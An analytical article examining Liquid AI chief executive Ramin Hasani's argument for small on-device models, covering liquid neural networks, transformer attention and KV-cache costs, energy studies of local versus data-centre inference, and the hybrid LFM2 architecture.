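# Ramin Hasani's argument for efficient, on-device AI over scaling transformers

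## What Hasani argues, and why transformers are costly to run

Ramin Hasani is a machine learning researcher and the co-founder and chief executive of Liquid AI, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that builds small AI models for phones, laptops, cars and other machines outside data centres. He argues that answering nearly every request with ever larger models in data centres wastes energy and memory. Most of those large models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Hasani thinks that models a small fraction of their size could do much everyday work on hardware people already own, and that a design other than the standard transformer makes the best use of that hardware. Liquid AI sells such models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, which is a reason to check it.

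### From a worm's neurons to Liquid AI

Hasani started the underlying research in 2015 as a doctoral student at Vienna University of Technology, together with Mathias Lechner, now Liquid AI's chief technology officer. They studied *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm whose nervous system of roughly 300 cells biologists had already mapped in full. The worm's neurons respond in degrees and do not fire all-or-nothing spikes, so smooth equations describe them, and the usual training method for neural networks works on smooth equations. Out of this came what Hasani named liquid neural networks. In an early version, the state *x* of each unit changes over time like this:

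dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] · x + f(x, I) · A

Here *I* is the input, *f* is a small learned function, and *τ* and *A* are learned constants. The bracketed term sets how quickly the unit's state fades. Because the input appears in that term, the unit's response speed changes with the input, even after training. "Liquid" refers only to this change in speed. The learned numbers stay fixed, and Hasani explicitly says that these networks do not keep learning in use.

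The result he cites most often is that 19 such neurons can drive a car. In Digital Disruption's *CEO of Liquid AI Ramin Hasani Says a Worm Is Changing*, a podcast interview from about January 2025, he said the system also had "a convolutional neural network on top of it". This conventional vision network turned the camera images into a compact description, which the 19 neurons turned into steering. The result is still striking, but it shows that a tiny controller can be enough once a larger network has processed the images. It is not evidence about language, and Hasani himself called it "a very simple kind of application" compared with generative AI.

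The idea was hard to scale up because a computer has to solve each unit's differential equation step by step, and the amount of computation grows steeply as units are added. In November 2022, Hasani and colleagues published a closed-form version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a formula that gives each unit's state directly, without the step-by-step solver. A magazine profile followed, then many emails from investors. In March 2023, Hasani and Lechner founded Liquid AI with Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus, who directs the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's computer science and AI laboratory. As Hasani tells it, the thesis was roughly to ask what billions of neurons could do if 19 can drive a car.

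In *Intelligence on the Edge*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview dated 4 July 2026, Hasani explained that even the closed-form networks must run in sequence, because their nested nonlinear terms don't break up into the parallel matrix multiplications that modern chips do well. He put their practical ceiling at perhaps one to ten million neurons. The company's commercial products, the Liquid Foundation Models (LFMs), are general models for text, images and audio. They keep the idea of input-dependent processing but use much simpler layers, along with some transformer layers.

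### What it costs to run a transformer

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token.

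Some models use only some of their parameters at a time. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) has 24 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of twelve. All 24 billion must still be stored, which takes 48 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, or 12 gigabytes at 4 bits.

On a phone or laptop, fetching data from memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does. To produce each new token of an answer, the chip has to fetch all the active parameters from memory again. If an 8-billion-parameter model is compressed to 4 gigabytes and a laptop's memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the laptop cannot produce more than 25 tokens a second, however fast its processor is. This limit applies to other designs as well as transformers, and halving a model's size halves the time spent fetching parameters in either case.

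What *is* peculiar to transformers is attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. In "the river burst its bank", attention is how "river" affects the handling of "bank". For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

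output for token i = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i, with w(i, j) = softmax over j of (q(i) · k(j) / √d)

Here *d* is the length of each query and key, and the softmax function turns raw scores into weights. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, for a total of n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in a text of n tokens. A thousand tokens take 500,500 comparisons and two thousand take 2,001,000, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples attention's work.

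Inference has two stages. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the prompt's length. During decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time, comparing each new token with everything so far. To avoid recomputing all the old keys and values at every step, the software stores them in the KV cache (for "key" and "value"). This cache grows with the context, the text the model takes into account at once.

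The cache gets large in long contexts. Suppose a model has 32 attention layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value is a list of 128 2-byte numbers. These are ordinary dimensions for a model of about 8 billion parameters. Every token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A context of 32,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, takes up 4.2 gigabytes, slightly more than the squeezed model itself. On the laptop above, the cache doubles memory use. It also halves speed, because the chip must fetch both the cache and the parameters for every new token. A data centre can fetch the parameters once for a whole batch of users, but each user's context still needs its own cache.

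This problem is worse on devices because nobody can add memory to a phone. In an interview reported in *Liquid AI builds personal AI around device-level context* (Anthony, 2026), Jeffrey Li, Liquid AI's chief operating officer, said that AI agents tend to keep what they know about the user in an ever-growing text file, whereas on a device "you have fixed compute". Liquid AI uses its own models to decide which information to keep and how to compress it.

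### Does energy use rise "exponentially"?

Hasani's most quotable complaint about transformers gets this arithmetic wrong by calling quadratic growth exponential. In October 2025 he spoke to the Indonesian news outlet VOI at Expand North Star, a technology fair in Dubai. VOI's *Liquid AI Develops Transformer Replacement Technology With Energy Saving Solutions* quotes him as saying that transformers process data quadratically and that, as they process more, "the energy consumption increases exponentially". The article's English reads like a translation, but he has made the same mistake in English. In theCUBE's *Ramin Hasani, Liquid AI* (2025), a video interview published on 21 October, he began to say "exponential" and corrected himself mid-sentence to "quadratically". A month later, again on theCUBE, he said "this energy goes exponentially high".

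People often use "exponentially" loosely to mean "a lot". When Hasani is more precise, he gets the mathematics right, as in the *Digital Disruption* interview, where he described a transformer's computation as quadratic and its memory as linear. Quadratic growth is far slower than exponential growth. Doubling the text quadruples the work if growth is quadratic, whereas exponential growth would mean that every fixed addition to the text multiplies the work by the same factor. If each extra thousand tokens doubled the work, a prompt of 100,000 tokens would need 2⁹⁹ times as much work as a prompt of 1,000, and nobody could have run one.

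Even "quadratic" overstates the case for most prompts, since it applies only to attention's comparisons and averages. Everything else in the model handles tokens one by one, and that work grows in plain proportion to length. Rough arithmetic for the same 8-billion-parameter model, with internal lists of 4,096 numbers per token, gives these figures for prefill, in trillions of operations:

| Prompt length (tokens) | Attention's comparisons and averages | Everything else | Total | Growth in total if the prompt doubles |
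|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 times |
| 10,000 | 26 | 160 | 186 | 2.3 times |
| 100,000 | 2,600 | 1,600 | 4,200 | 3.2 times |

For a short question, the quadratic part of attention accounts for under 2 per cent of the operations. It overtakes everything else only at around 60,000 tokens. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of energy use, because moving data also uses energy, but moving the parameters and the cache doesn't produce exponential growth either.

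Hasani has a point about long contexts, such as whole books, large codebases, or the history of an agent that has been working all day. For a short request, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe, the compute needed depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and a smaller transformer would reduce it just as a smaller LFM would.

### The rest of the case

Hasani has cited energy use since Liquid AI launched in 2023, though his claims about it have changed. At first he talked mostly about *building* models. MIT News quotes him from *The Boston Globe* as saying that his kind of AI costs a fraction as much to develop, that "the carbon footprint is much lower", and that it gives "the same capabilities with a much smaller representation". He also promised TechCrunch "more capital efficient" models, a phrase that MIT News also recorded. In early 2025 he said that an LFM is ten times more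 efficient to build than a GPT, his shorthand for a transformer language model.

By 2026 Hasani's emphasis was on *serving* models to everyone who wants them. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the world must use the processors outside data centres "because we don't have enough energy to host" AI at the scale people now demand. He argued that nobody should use a model of the class of Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful line, to extract data from a document. In his view, simpler models should do the simple jobs and leave the cloud for the most sophisticated problems.

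This argument is about allocation, and it is more careful than the remark about exponential growth. It holds only if simple jobs account for a good share of the energy that AI uses, and if a phone or laptop can do them with less energy than a busy data centre. Hasani didn't establish either point in that conversation, and he gave no figure for the shortfall. He did say that smartphone sales come to about $500 billion a year, roughly as much as the data-centre market, and his interviewer, Nathan Labenz, spoke of "dark compute" sitting idle in people's pockets. But sales are a poor measure of the computing power available for AI, because a good part of a phone's price pays for the screen, the camera and the radio, and the hardware left for AI has to run off a battery.

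Hasani also often cites the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. He doesn't claim to be close to that efficiency, and he told Labenz that today's algorithms won't reach it, partly because the brain is the product of an immense amount of evolution.

Hasani made his largest claim about memory savings in early 2025, when he said that LFMs need 10 to 1,000 times less memory than transformers, with the advantage growing as the context gets longer. Constellation Research's *Liquid AI launches non-transformer genAI models*, an analyst's note on the first LFMs, relayed a similar claim that the models process long inputs without slowing down or needing more memory. Hasani's range is too wide to be very useful, because the savings depend on the length of the text and on which transformer is used for comparison.

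Small size makes a model faster and cheaper to run. A model inside a car answers without contacting a server and keeps working when the connection drops. Hasani told Digital Disruption that businesses could "host foundation models for free", then added that the models still use the device's battery. A *Forbes* reporter later left out that qualification. MIT News' *AI Costs Too Much. The Reckoning Is Here* quotes the line "There's no cost to host them" from an October 2026 article. The company offering the service may well stop paying for servers, but its customers then supply the hardware and electricity.

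Two further claims concern who benefits. Data that never leaves the device stays private, Hasani says, and models that run on cheap hardware can reach people whom data centres don't serve. "Democratizing AI depends on making it efficient enough to run everywhere," he said in AMD's *Rethinking AI from Silicon to Systems* (2026). (AMD makes the chips in question and led a funding round for Liquid AI.)

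Hasani's argument assumes that small models are good enough, and his statements about that vary a good deal. In October 2025 he told theCUBE that a model with 300 million parameters performs as well as GPT-5 on specialised applications. The following July Labenz asked whether a 24-billion-parameter LFM, eighty times larger, could run a personal assistant out of the box. Hasani said no: "None of the local models today are there." He said they need fine-tuning, meaning further training on the particular job, which costs between tens of dollars and the low thousands. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns narrow tasks and the other an assistant that handles many, but the first alone would give a listener far too optimistic a view of small models.

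### Replacement or division of labour?

Most of what Hasani has said at length about transformers is milder than VOI's statement that he considers them unfit as a sustainable long-term foundation for AI. That statement is the outlet's paraphrase, and it can make him sound as if he wants to get rid of transformers and data centers.

Hasani states his position most clearly in *The case for liquid foundation models*, an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey. Asked how to divide investment between devices and the cloud, he replied, "I believe in a hybrid future", and said the world needs all the infrastructure now being built. He thinks frontier AI can discover new science and perhaps help cure cancer, but that it will take "a lot of energy that we do not have". On-device models would handle day-to-day problems in the meantime.

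Hasani does not seem to have softened over time. The division of labour was in his argument all along, and the harsher version seems to come from the occasion, or from VOI's summary of it. McKinsey's interview is undated. It calls Liquid AI a unicorn, a private company worth more than a billion dollars, which places it after the funding round that AMD led in December 2024, and it was online by 12 June 2026. That window is too wide to show whether he changed his mind, but the dated interviews are more useful. In early 2025 the host of *Digital Disruption* asked whether liquid models might replace everything else. Hasani said "There is that potential," and then that "we can cohabit" with the other models. In the same month as the Dubai fair he told theCUBE that "the future is going to be a hybrid solution", with AI scientists in the cloud and private or urgent tasks on the device.

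Hasani's position on architecture looks narrower than it was. In early 2025 he said that LFMs "consistently outperform transformers", that the company had scaled them to just under 100 billion parameters, and that going further looked promising. He imagined large LFMs in data centres doing what ChatGPT does on much less power. Eighteen months later he told The Cognitive Revolution that larger networks should have less built-in structure, and that transformers succeed at trillions of parameters because they have so little. If you add structure at that scale, he said, "things become completely messed up". He had spent years trying to avoid attention's quadratic scaling, but now said "maybe we really need N to the power two". He said alternative designs were worth using below some size, which he put loosely at anywhere from 100 billion to a trillion parameters. This considerable concession makes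 his position easier to defend, but it leaves frontier models, the largest energy users in AI, running on roughly the architecture he criticizes.

Hasani's case for small models combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that small models on people's own devices can do much of the work that now goes to large models in data centres. The second is that they need a different architecture to do it. Hasani tends to argue for both at once, since an LFM is both small and unusual. But if an ordinary transformer, shrunk to fit a phone, summarised its owner's email well, that would support the first claim and count against the second. And an LFM that runs twice as fast as a transformer of the same size may have a better architecture but still be too weak for the job.

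## Can small local models take over work from large ones in data centres?

### The case for scale

Supporters of large central models point out that as developers have used more computing power, their models have kept gaining abilities that smaller and older ones lacked. The hardest work is often also the most valuable, so on this view it makes sense to build the most capable model possible and let everyone share it. A data centre can also keep the same chips busy serving thousands of users, while the processor in a phone is idle for most of the day.

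The Remote Labor Index gives a good idea of what the hardest work looks like. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The best AI agent managed 2.5 per cent of the projects in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 managed 16.1 per cent in July 2026. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at 41.3 per cent, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports that the new models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form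 in 30 hours.

Model size only partly explains the latest jump. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent back poor work, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project while its rivals had $50. Anthropic doesn't give parameter counts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from a bigger model. Still, Hasani doesn't dispute that work like this belongs in the cloud.

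Fable 5.2 is also expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic sells one of the most capable models, but it too matches the model to the difficulty of the job, and recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. The remaining dispute is over how much of the work is easy and whether that part should leave the data centre.

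### How much of the work is easy enough?

The largest attempt to measure this is *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI. They gave about a million queries to more than twenty "local" models, defined as those with at most 20 billion active parameters. Half of the queries were real ChatGPT prompts from a collection called WildChat. Nearly all the rest were reasoning questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, and about 38,500 were multiple-choice exam questions. Every exchange was one question and one answer.

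A multiple-choice answer counted as correct if it matched the answer key. For the reasoning questions, a language model compared each answer with a reference answer. Most chat prompts have no right answer, so a language model compared the local model's reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. A win or a tie for the local model counted as a success.

The study's headline figure is that at least one local model succeeded on 88.7 per cent of the queries. This is easy to misread, because reaching that rate in practice would require knowing in advance which of the twenty-odd models would get each query right. If twenty models guessed independently and at random on a question with ten options, at least one would be right 88 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The real models did far better than guess, but picking the best result after the fact raises the score of any large group.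 The researchers say this when explaining how their local models, taken together, beat the best frontier model on three of the four sets of queries.

The results for single models are more useful for deciding what to install. Averaged over the four sets, success ranged from 49.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to 71.4 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Calling the larger model local is generous, because its 120 billion parameters take up about 60 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, although it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. The researchers ran it on a desktop Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the local models and the three frontier models.

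| Model | Parameter memory at 4 bits | Chat | Reasoning | Graduate-level exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4 GB | 50.2 | 57.9 | 51.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 GB | 77.3 | 67.3 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 GB | 89.2 | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | data centre only | 81.9 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | data centre only | 88.1 | 76.9 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | data centre only | 89.5 | 77.9 | 66.5 |

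Oddly, GPT-OSS-120B, a free model, beats GPT-5, the flagship OpenAI was selling at the time, in the chat column. The free model may be better at chat, but it seems more likely that the test doesn't separate good answers from excellent ones, or that the judge's scores favoured a certain style. This matters less than it may seem, because someone who wants a recipe or a polite email only needs a good enough answer. The frontier models keep a clear lead on the reasoning questions. All the local models together solved only about 41 per cent of those in architecture and engineering.

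The frontier models in the comparison date from 2025, before most of the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index. Local models have also improved quickly, with the best single model succeeding on 23.2 per cent of the queries in 2023, 48.7 per cent in 2024 and 71.3 per cent in 2025. Any estimate of the share of work that can move to local models will therefore soon be out of date. It may become too low as local models improve, or too high as better models lead people to ask for more.

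The study is named after its measure of efficiency, the share of correct answers divided by the chip's average power draw. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that this measure rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gain came from accuracy, which rose 3.1-fold. Power fell by a factor of 1.7, from roughly 290 watts on an NVIDIA workstation card to 170 on Apple's M4 Max, a chip used in desktop and laptop Macs.

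### Phones and longer tasks

Watts measure how fast a device uses energy, so accuracy per watt ignores how long each query takes. In the study's appendix on phones, an iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits got 38 per cent of a sample of queries right, drawing 9.5 watts for about 37 seconds per query. The M4 Max, running the same model, got 44.5 per cent right, drawing 240 watts for 3.5 seconds. The phone's accuracy per watt is seven times higher, but its advantage is much smaller, though still good, when measured by energy per correct answer, where it uses about half as much.

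Each query used about 350 joules on the phone's chip. A battery like the iPhone 14's holds about 12.7 watt-hours, or 46,000 joules, so a full charge would cover about 130 such answers if the phone did nothing else. Battery life might be tolerable, but few people would wait half a minute for an answer that is probably wrong. The researchers suggest using phones only for the lightest queries.

Another appendix covers a small sample of 245 multi-step tasks, in which an agent uses tools or a computer's command line. MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 per cent of the command-line tasks on the M4 Max and 39.7 per cent on a server. On the general-assistant tasks, it completed 14.2 per cent on the Mac and 16.4 per cent on the server. The Mac took about eleven times as long. The researchers take this as a sign that their findings carry over to agents, but they compared the same model on different hardware.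 Their results show that the Mac can run the model almost as accurately as a server can. They don't establish whether the model could replace a frontier one, and a success rate of one in seven on the assistant tasks isn't encouraging.

### Where the energy saving comes from

Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that sending easy queries to local models and hard ones to the cloud cut energy use by 60 to 80 per cent. But when they ran the same model on a local chip and a data-centre chip, one query at a time, the local chip (Apple's M4 Max) used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy per correct answer as the data-centre chip (NVIDIA's B200).

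An illustrative example reconciles them. Suppose a large cloud model uses 10 units of energy to answer a query, a small model in the same data centre uses 1, and the same small model on a laptop uses 1.6 to 2.3. Switching to the small model in the data centre saves 9 units, while switching to it on the laptop saves 7.7 to 8.4. The laptop uses less energy than the large cloud model only because it runs a smaller model. The researchers agree that the "dominant effect is the reduction in model size".

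The routing result comes from a simulation of 80.2 million queries over one day, in which four small models on M4 Max chips shared the work with Qwen3-235B in a data centre. A perfect router, one that always identified which queries a small model could handle, cut energy use by 80.4 per cent. A router that was right 80 per cent of the time cut it by 64.3 per cent, and one that was right 60 per cent of the time by 48.4 per cent. These savings are close to the perfect router's saving multiplied by each router's accuracy, because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. A routing mistake in the simulation therefore wastes energy but never gives the user a bad answer, whereas a real router will sometimes send a hard question to a small model that answers it confidently and wrongly.

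Another reason the top figure looks too good is that the simulation seems to count almost none of the electricity that the devices use. With perfect routing, the local models took 80.7 per cent of the queries and energy use fell by 80.4 per cent. This is possible only if local answers use almost no energy or if the queries that moved were the ones that used the most, but those queries were the easier ones. Elsewhere in the study, an 8-billion-parameter model on the M4 Max used about 15 kilojoules per query. For that to be negligible, the cloud model would have to use something like a kilowatt-hour per query, enough to run a microwave oven for an hour.

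The study's cost savings, 59 per cent with the 80-per-cent router, have even less to do with devices. The researchers priced every model, including the small ones, at the rates of OpenRouter, a marketplace for cloud models. In August 2025 a million tokens of output from GPT-OSS-20B cost 14 cents there. Fable 5.2 now costs $40, nearly 300 times as much. Someone who wants cheaper answers can get most of the savings by choosing a smaller cloud model, without buying any hardware.

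### Shared chips against devices people already own

The comparison between the B200 and the M4 Max is skewed in the Mac's favour because it is based on single queries, whereas data centres process many users' queries as a batch. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that handling 64 queries together on the B200 cut energy per correct answer by a factor of 11 to 20. A laptop user rarely has enough queries at once to get a similar saving.

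Qwen3-8B on the M4 Max used about 26 kilojoules per correct answer, while GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and more accurate model, used less than 1 kilojoule on a busy B200. In the illustrative example, if batching cuts both cloud figures by a factor of twelve, the large cloud model drops to 0.8 units and the laptop stays at 1.6 to 2.3, so the small local model uses more energy than the large one whose work it was supposed to take over.

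Phones come closer to matching a data centre, though they still use more energy than a busy server. *The Battery Price of edge AI* (Guégain and Coignion, 2026) tested 18 versions of small transformers on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an NVIDIA A100. For each token of output, the Pixel used nearly three times as much energy as the server processing 100 prompts together, and the iPhone nearly twice as much. Both phones used less energy than the server when it handled one prompt at a time. Local AI can therefore be greener than a company's half-idle private server, but less green than a large provider's busy one.

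Guégain and Coignion estimated the phones' carbon footprint per token at five to seven times the batched server's after adding the emissions from making the hardware. I am less confident in this figure.

 

That figure depends on the assumption that a worn battery leads people to replace the whole phone. They therefore attribute the emissions from making the phone to its battery, and these make up more than four-fifths of the phones' total. Somebody who buys a new phone every three years regardless adds no manufacturing emissions by running a model on the old one. Without phone manufacture on either side, the gap shrinks by rough arithmetic to less than a factor of two. The phones and the data-centre hardware were also a few years old. Their advice, which doesn't depend on the exact ratio, is to find the most efficient model that meets the user's needs and then run it remotely.

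*EnerInfer* (2026) found that, at default settings, a phone drew about 1.4 times as much power when it polished a text itself as when it sent the text to the cloud. Adjusting the speeds of the AI processor and the memory produced 38 per cent more tokens per joule. Heat is also a limit, since the back of a phone should stay below 42°C to be comfortable to hold.

All these ratios are somewhat uncertain. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) reports 1.6 watt-hours per query for cloud models and 5.9 to 10.3 for large open models on a Mac Studio, but its cloud figure is an estimate from the literature. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that public figures for energy per query differ more than tenfold, and that many benchmarks ignore batching. Still, the comparisons consistently show that a busy data centre uses less electricity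 than a personal device to run the same model.

Hasani's side can reasonably reply that people already own their phones and laptops, and that a query run on one needs no new data centre, grid connection or scarce AI chip. If data-centre capacity is scarce, it could be reasonable to use more electricity in total to get around the shortage. This is a different argument from saving energy, but Hasani's allies tend to merge the two. In the conversation that AMD published, its technology chief, Mark Papermaster, said that moving suitable work to devices can dramatically reduce overall energy demand. The measurements support this only where the device runs a smaller model and the data centre would have run the large one inefficiently enough. Hasani and Papermaster also look forward to agents that run on the device all day and act without being asked. Such agents would create work that nobody now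 sends to a data centre, and could raise total energy use even if each answer took less energy.

### "Up to 1,000 times smaller"

Hasani told McKinsey that LFMs match the quality of frontier models on specialised applications while being "up to 1,000 times smaller". If a frontier model has a trillion parameters, the equivalent LFM could have as few as one billion. Independent studies of other small models make this believable for some tasks, although the figure sounds like marketing.

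The best evidence comes from relation extraction, the task of identifying how people, places and things in a text are connected, such as who works for which company. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports average scores on seven standard tests, where 1 is perfect. A model with half a billion parameters scored 0.828 after fine-tuning, and one with 3 billion scored 0.844. GPT-5.4 scored 0.693 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.662. The small models were given two worked examples in each prompt and the large ones none, but a 3-billion-parameter model without examples still scored 0.821. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much larger they are. To be 1,000 times the size of the half-billion-parameter model, a frontier model would need 500 billion parameters, which is quite plausible.

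Part of the small models' advantage is that fine-tuning teaches them the test's labelling conventions. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), the tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points at sorting documents into a fixed list of categories. Much of the benefit of tuning came from keeping to the list, while GPT-5 invented category names of its own. On real-world data the lead shrank to 7.4 points. That is still useful to a business that needs exactly those categories, but it doesn't mean that the small model understands security better.

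Whether a small model beats a frontier model also depends on which frontier model it is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a tuned 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna (0.806) but below Claude Sonnet 5 (0.846).

In *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, Cersosimo (2026) tested nine models with 3 billion parameters or fewer on 1,085 multiple-choice questions. In line with all three results, he judges some of them good enough to serve as local experts on narrow, structured work, but doesn't expect them to match the general ability of frontier models.

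Narrow work may be more common than it looks, because large jobs contain many small ones. An agent that spends a day on a software project also makes hundreds of routine calls to fill in a form or choose a tool. *Exstill* (2026), a chip designer's report, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues (2025) that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the large-model calls in three open agent systems. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. Using a smaller model can cut serving costs for a cloud provider as well as for a phone owner.

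Hasani's claim holds for some well-defined tasks, if there are examples to train on and the task stays the same, but it doesn't hold as a general claim about quality. The small models that succeeded in the relation-extraction and anxiety studies are ordinary transformers from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, so their results support his case for small models but not for changing the architecture.

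## Does saving memory and time require a different architecture?

An ordinary transformer can already be small enough for a phone, so a new architecture is worthwhile only if it saves something besides size. Liquid AI began with networks very unlike transformers, but its newest models use attention in almost half of their layers.

### From liquid networks to LFM2

Liquid networks have to run one step at a time, but a linear update rule lets a chip process many steps in parallel. If each step computes new state = a · old state + b, with a and b taken from the input, then two consecutive steps are equivalent to one step of the same form, with multiplier a₂a₁ and constant a₂b₁ + b₂. A chip can merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, completing 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. In a liquid network, the multiplier depends on the old state through a nonlinear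 function, so the chip would have to compute the state between two steps before it could merge them.

State-space models use linear rules for this reason. They hold a summary of the text in a memory whose size stays fixed as the context grows. Hasani and colleagues built one called Liquid-S4, in which the update also depends on the input. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Liquid-S4 came out about a year and a half before Mamba, the state-space model that made the idea popular.

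Liquid AI released its first LFMs in 2024, with 1.3, 3.1 and 40.3 billion parameters. Constellation Research called them "non-transformer" models, but that label fits the 2025 generation, LFM2, much less well.

### How Liquid AI searched for a design

Hasani thinks the big AI labs let a few star researchers, whom he calls "the Avengers of the architectures", choose the architecture. Liquid AI had several such researchers, so it used an automated search to choose instead, which the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes.

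The search combined different types of layers in different orders and proportions. The options included ordinary attention, sliding-window attention (which looks back only a fixed number of tokens), short convolutions, state-space layers, Liquid-S4, the closed-form liquid network, and linear attention (which saves memory and computation by keeping a fixed-size summary in place of the KV cache).

The researchers trained each candidate on a reference dataset and scored it on more than 50 internal tests, including tests of mathematics, tool use and following instructions. They also ran the candidates on a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra phone and an AMD laptop chip, with contexts of about 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and measured how long each model took to begin its answer, how fast it produced tokens, and its peak memory use.

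They discarded every design that exceeded the limits on delay or memory. From the rest, they kept the designs on the Pareto frontier, which no other candidate could beat on quality, speed or memory without doing worse on another.

An earlier version of the search judged a model's quality by how well it predicted text and its efficiency by the size of its KV cache. Neither measure was a reliable guide to how well the model did real tasks or how it ran on a real device, so cache size alone is not enough to judge an architecture.

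At every model size, the search selected a design with many gated short convolutions and a few attention layers. LFM2-1.2B, with 1.2 billion parameters, uses ten convolution layers and six attention layers. Adding state-space or linear-attention layers didn't improve overall quality within the same limits, and usually made the model slower or increased its memory use. The released design contains no Liquid-S4 or closed-form liquid layers. The founders invented both, and it counts in the search's favor that neither was chosen.

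The result depends on the hardware, though. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* says the model relies on short convolutions because it was designed for ordinary phone-class CPUs and the software already tuned for them.

### What a gated short convolution does

For each token t, the layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a learned matrix to get three new lists, B(t), C(t) and x(t). It then computes:

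y(t) = B(t) ⊙ x(t)

z(t) = w₀ ⊙ y(t) + w₁ ⊙ y(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ y(t−2)

output(t) = W · (C(t) ⊙ z(t))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The gates B and C scale each number by an amount that depends on the current token. The middle line is the convolution, a weighted sum over the current token and the two before it. Its weights, w₀, w₁ and w₂, stay the same after training. W is another learned matrix.

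Each convolution layer has to store only two earlier lists, which take about 8 kilobytes in LFM2-1.2B however long the text is. But it carries information forward by at most two tokens, so all ten convolution layers together carry it by at most 20. If the murderer's name appears on page 5 of a novel and the user asks who the murderer is after page 50, only the attention layers can connect the question to the name.

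Hasani sees the gate as the simplest form of the liquid idea, because it makes the processing depend on the input. He argues that a gated model learns a way of responding as well as a set of fixed weights. LFM2 does resemble the original liquid networks, but only loosely. In those networks, the input changed how quickly each unit's state faded, whereas LFM2's convolutions have no lasting state. Gates were also common in recurrent networks before liquid ones, as Liquid AI acknowledges when it describes its early gates as a generalisation of those earlier gates. The company's term for its broader class of operators, "linear input-varying", also covers attention, so if dependence on the input is enough to make a model liquid, every transformer is liquid.

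LFM2 is better described as a pared-down hybrid, which combines some attention layers with others that need less memory and compute. This weakens the claim that Liquid AI has found a replacement for the transformer, though it isn't a criticism of LFM2 as a product.

### How much memory it saves

In each attention layer, LFM2-1.2B stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a list of 64 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number and the model's full context of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes:

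2 × 6 layers × 8 × 64 × 2 bytes × 32,768 = 402,653,184 bytes, or 384 MiB

If all 16 layers used attention, the cache would take 1,024 MiB (a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes). The hybrid therefore saves 640 MiB, slightly more than the model's own parameters take up at 4 bits each. That saving matters on a phone, but for a prompt of 1,000 tokens the hybrid saves only about 20 megabytes, too little to notice.

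LFM2's cache still grows in proportion to the context, so the saving stays at a factor of 2.7 however long the text gets. Hasani's early-2025 claim of 10 to 1,000 times less memory was about the first LFMs and doesn't apply to LFM2.

Grouped-query attention, a refinement that many transformers also use, saves more memory than replacing attention layers with convolutions. In LFM2-1.2B, 32 sets of queries share 8 sets of keys and values. Without sharing, the all-attention version would need a 4 GiB cache. Sharing cuts the cache by a factor of four, and replacing ten attention layers with convolutions cuts it by a further factor of 2.7.

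### Speed on a phone

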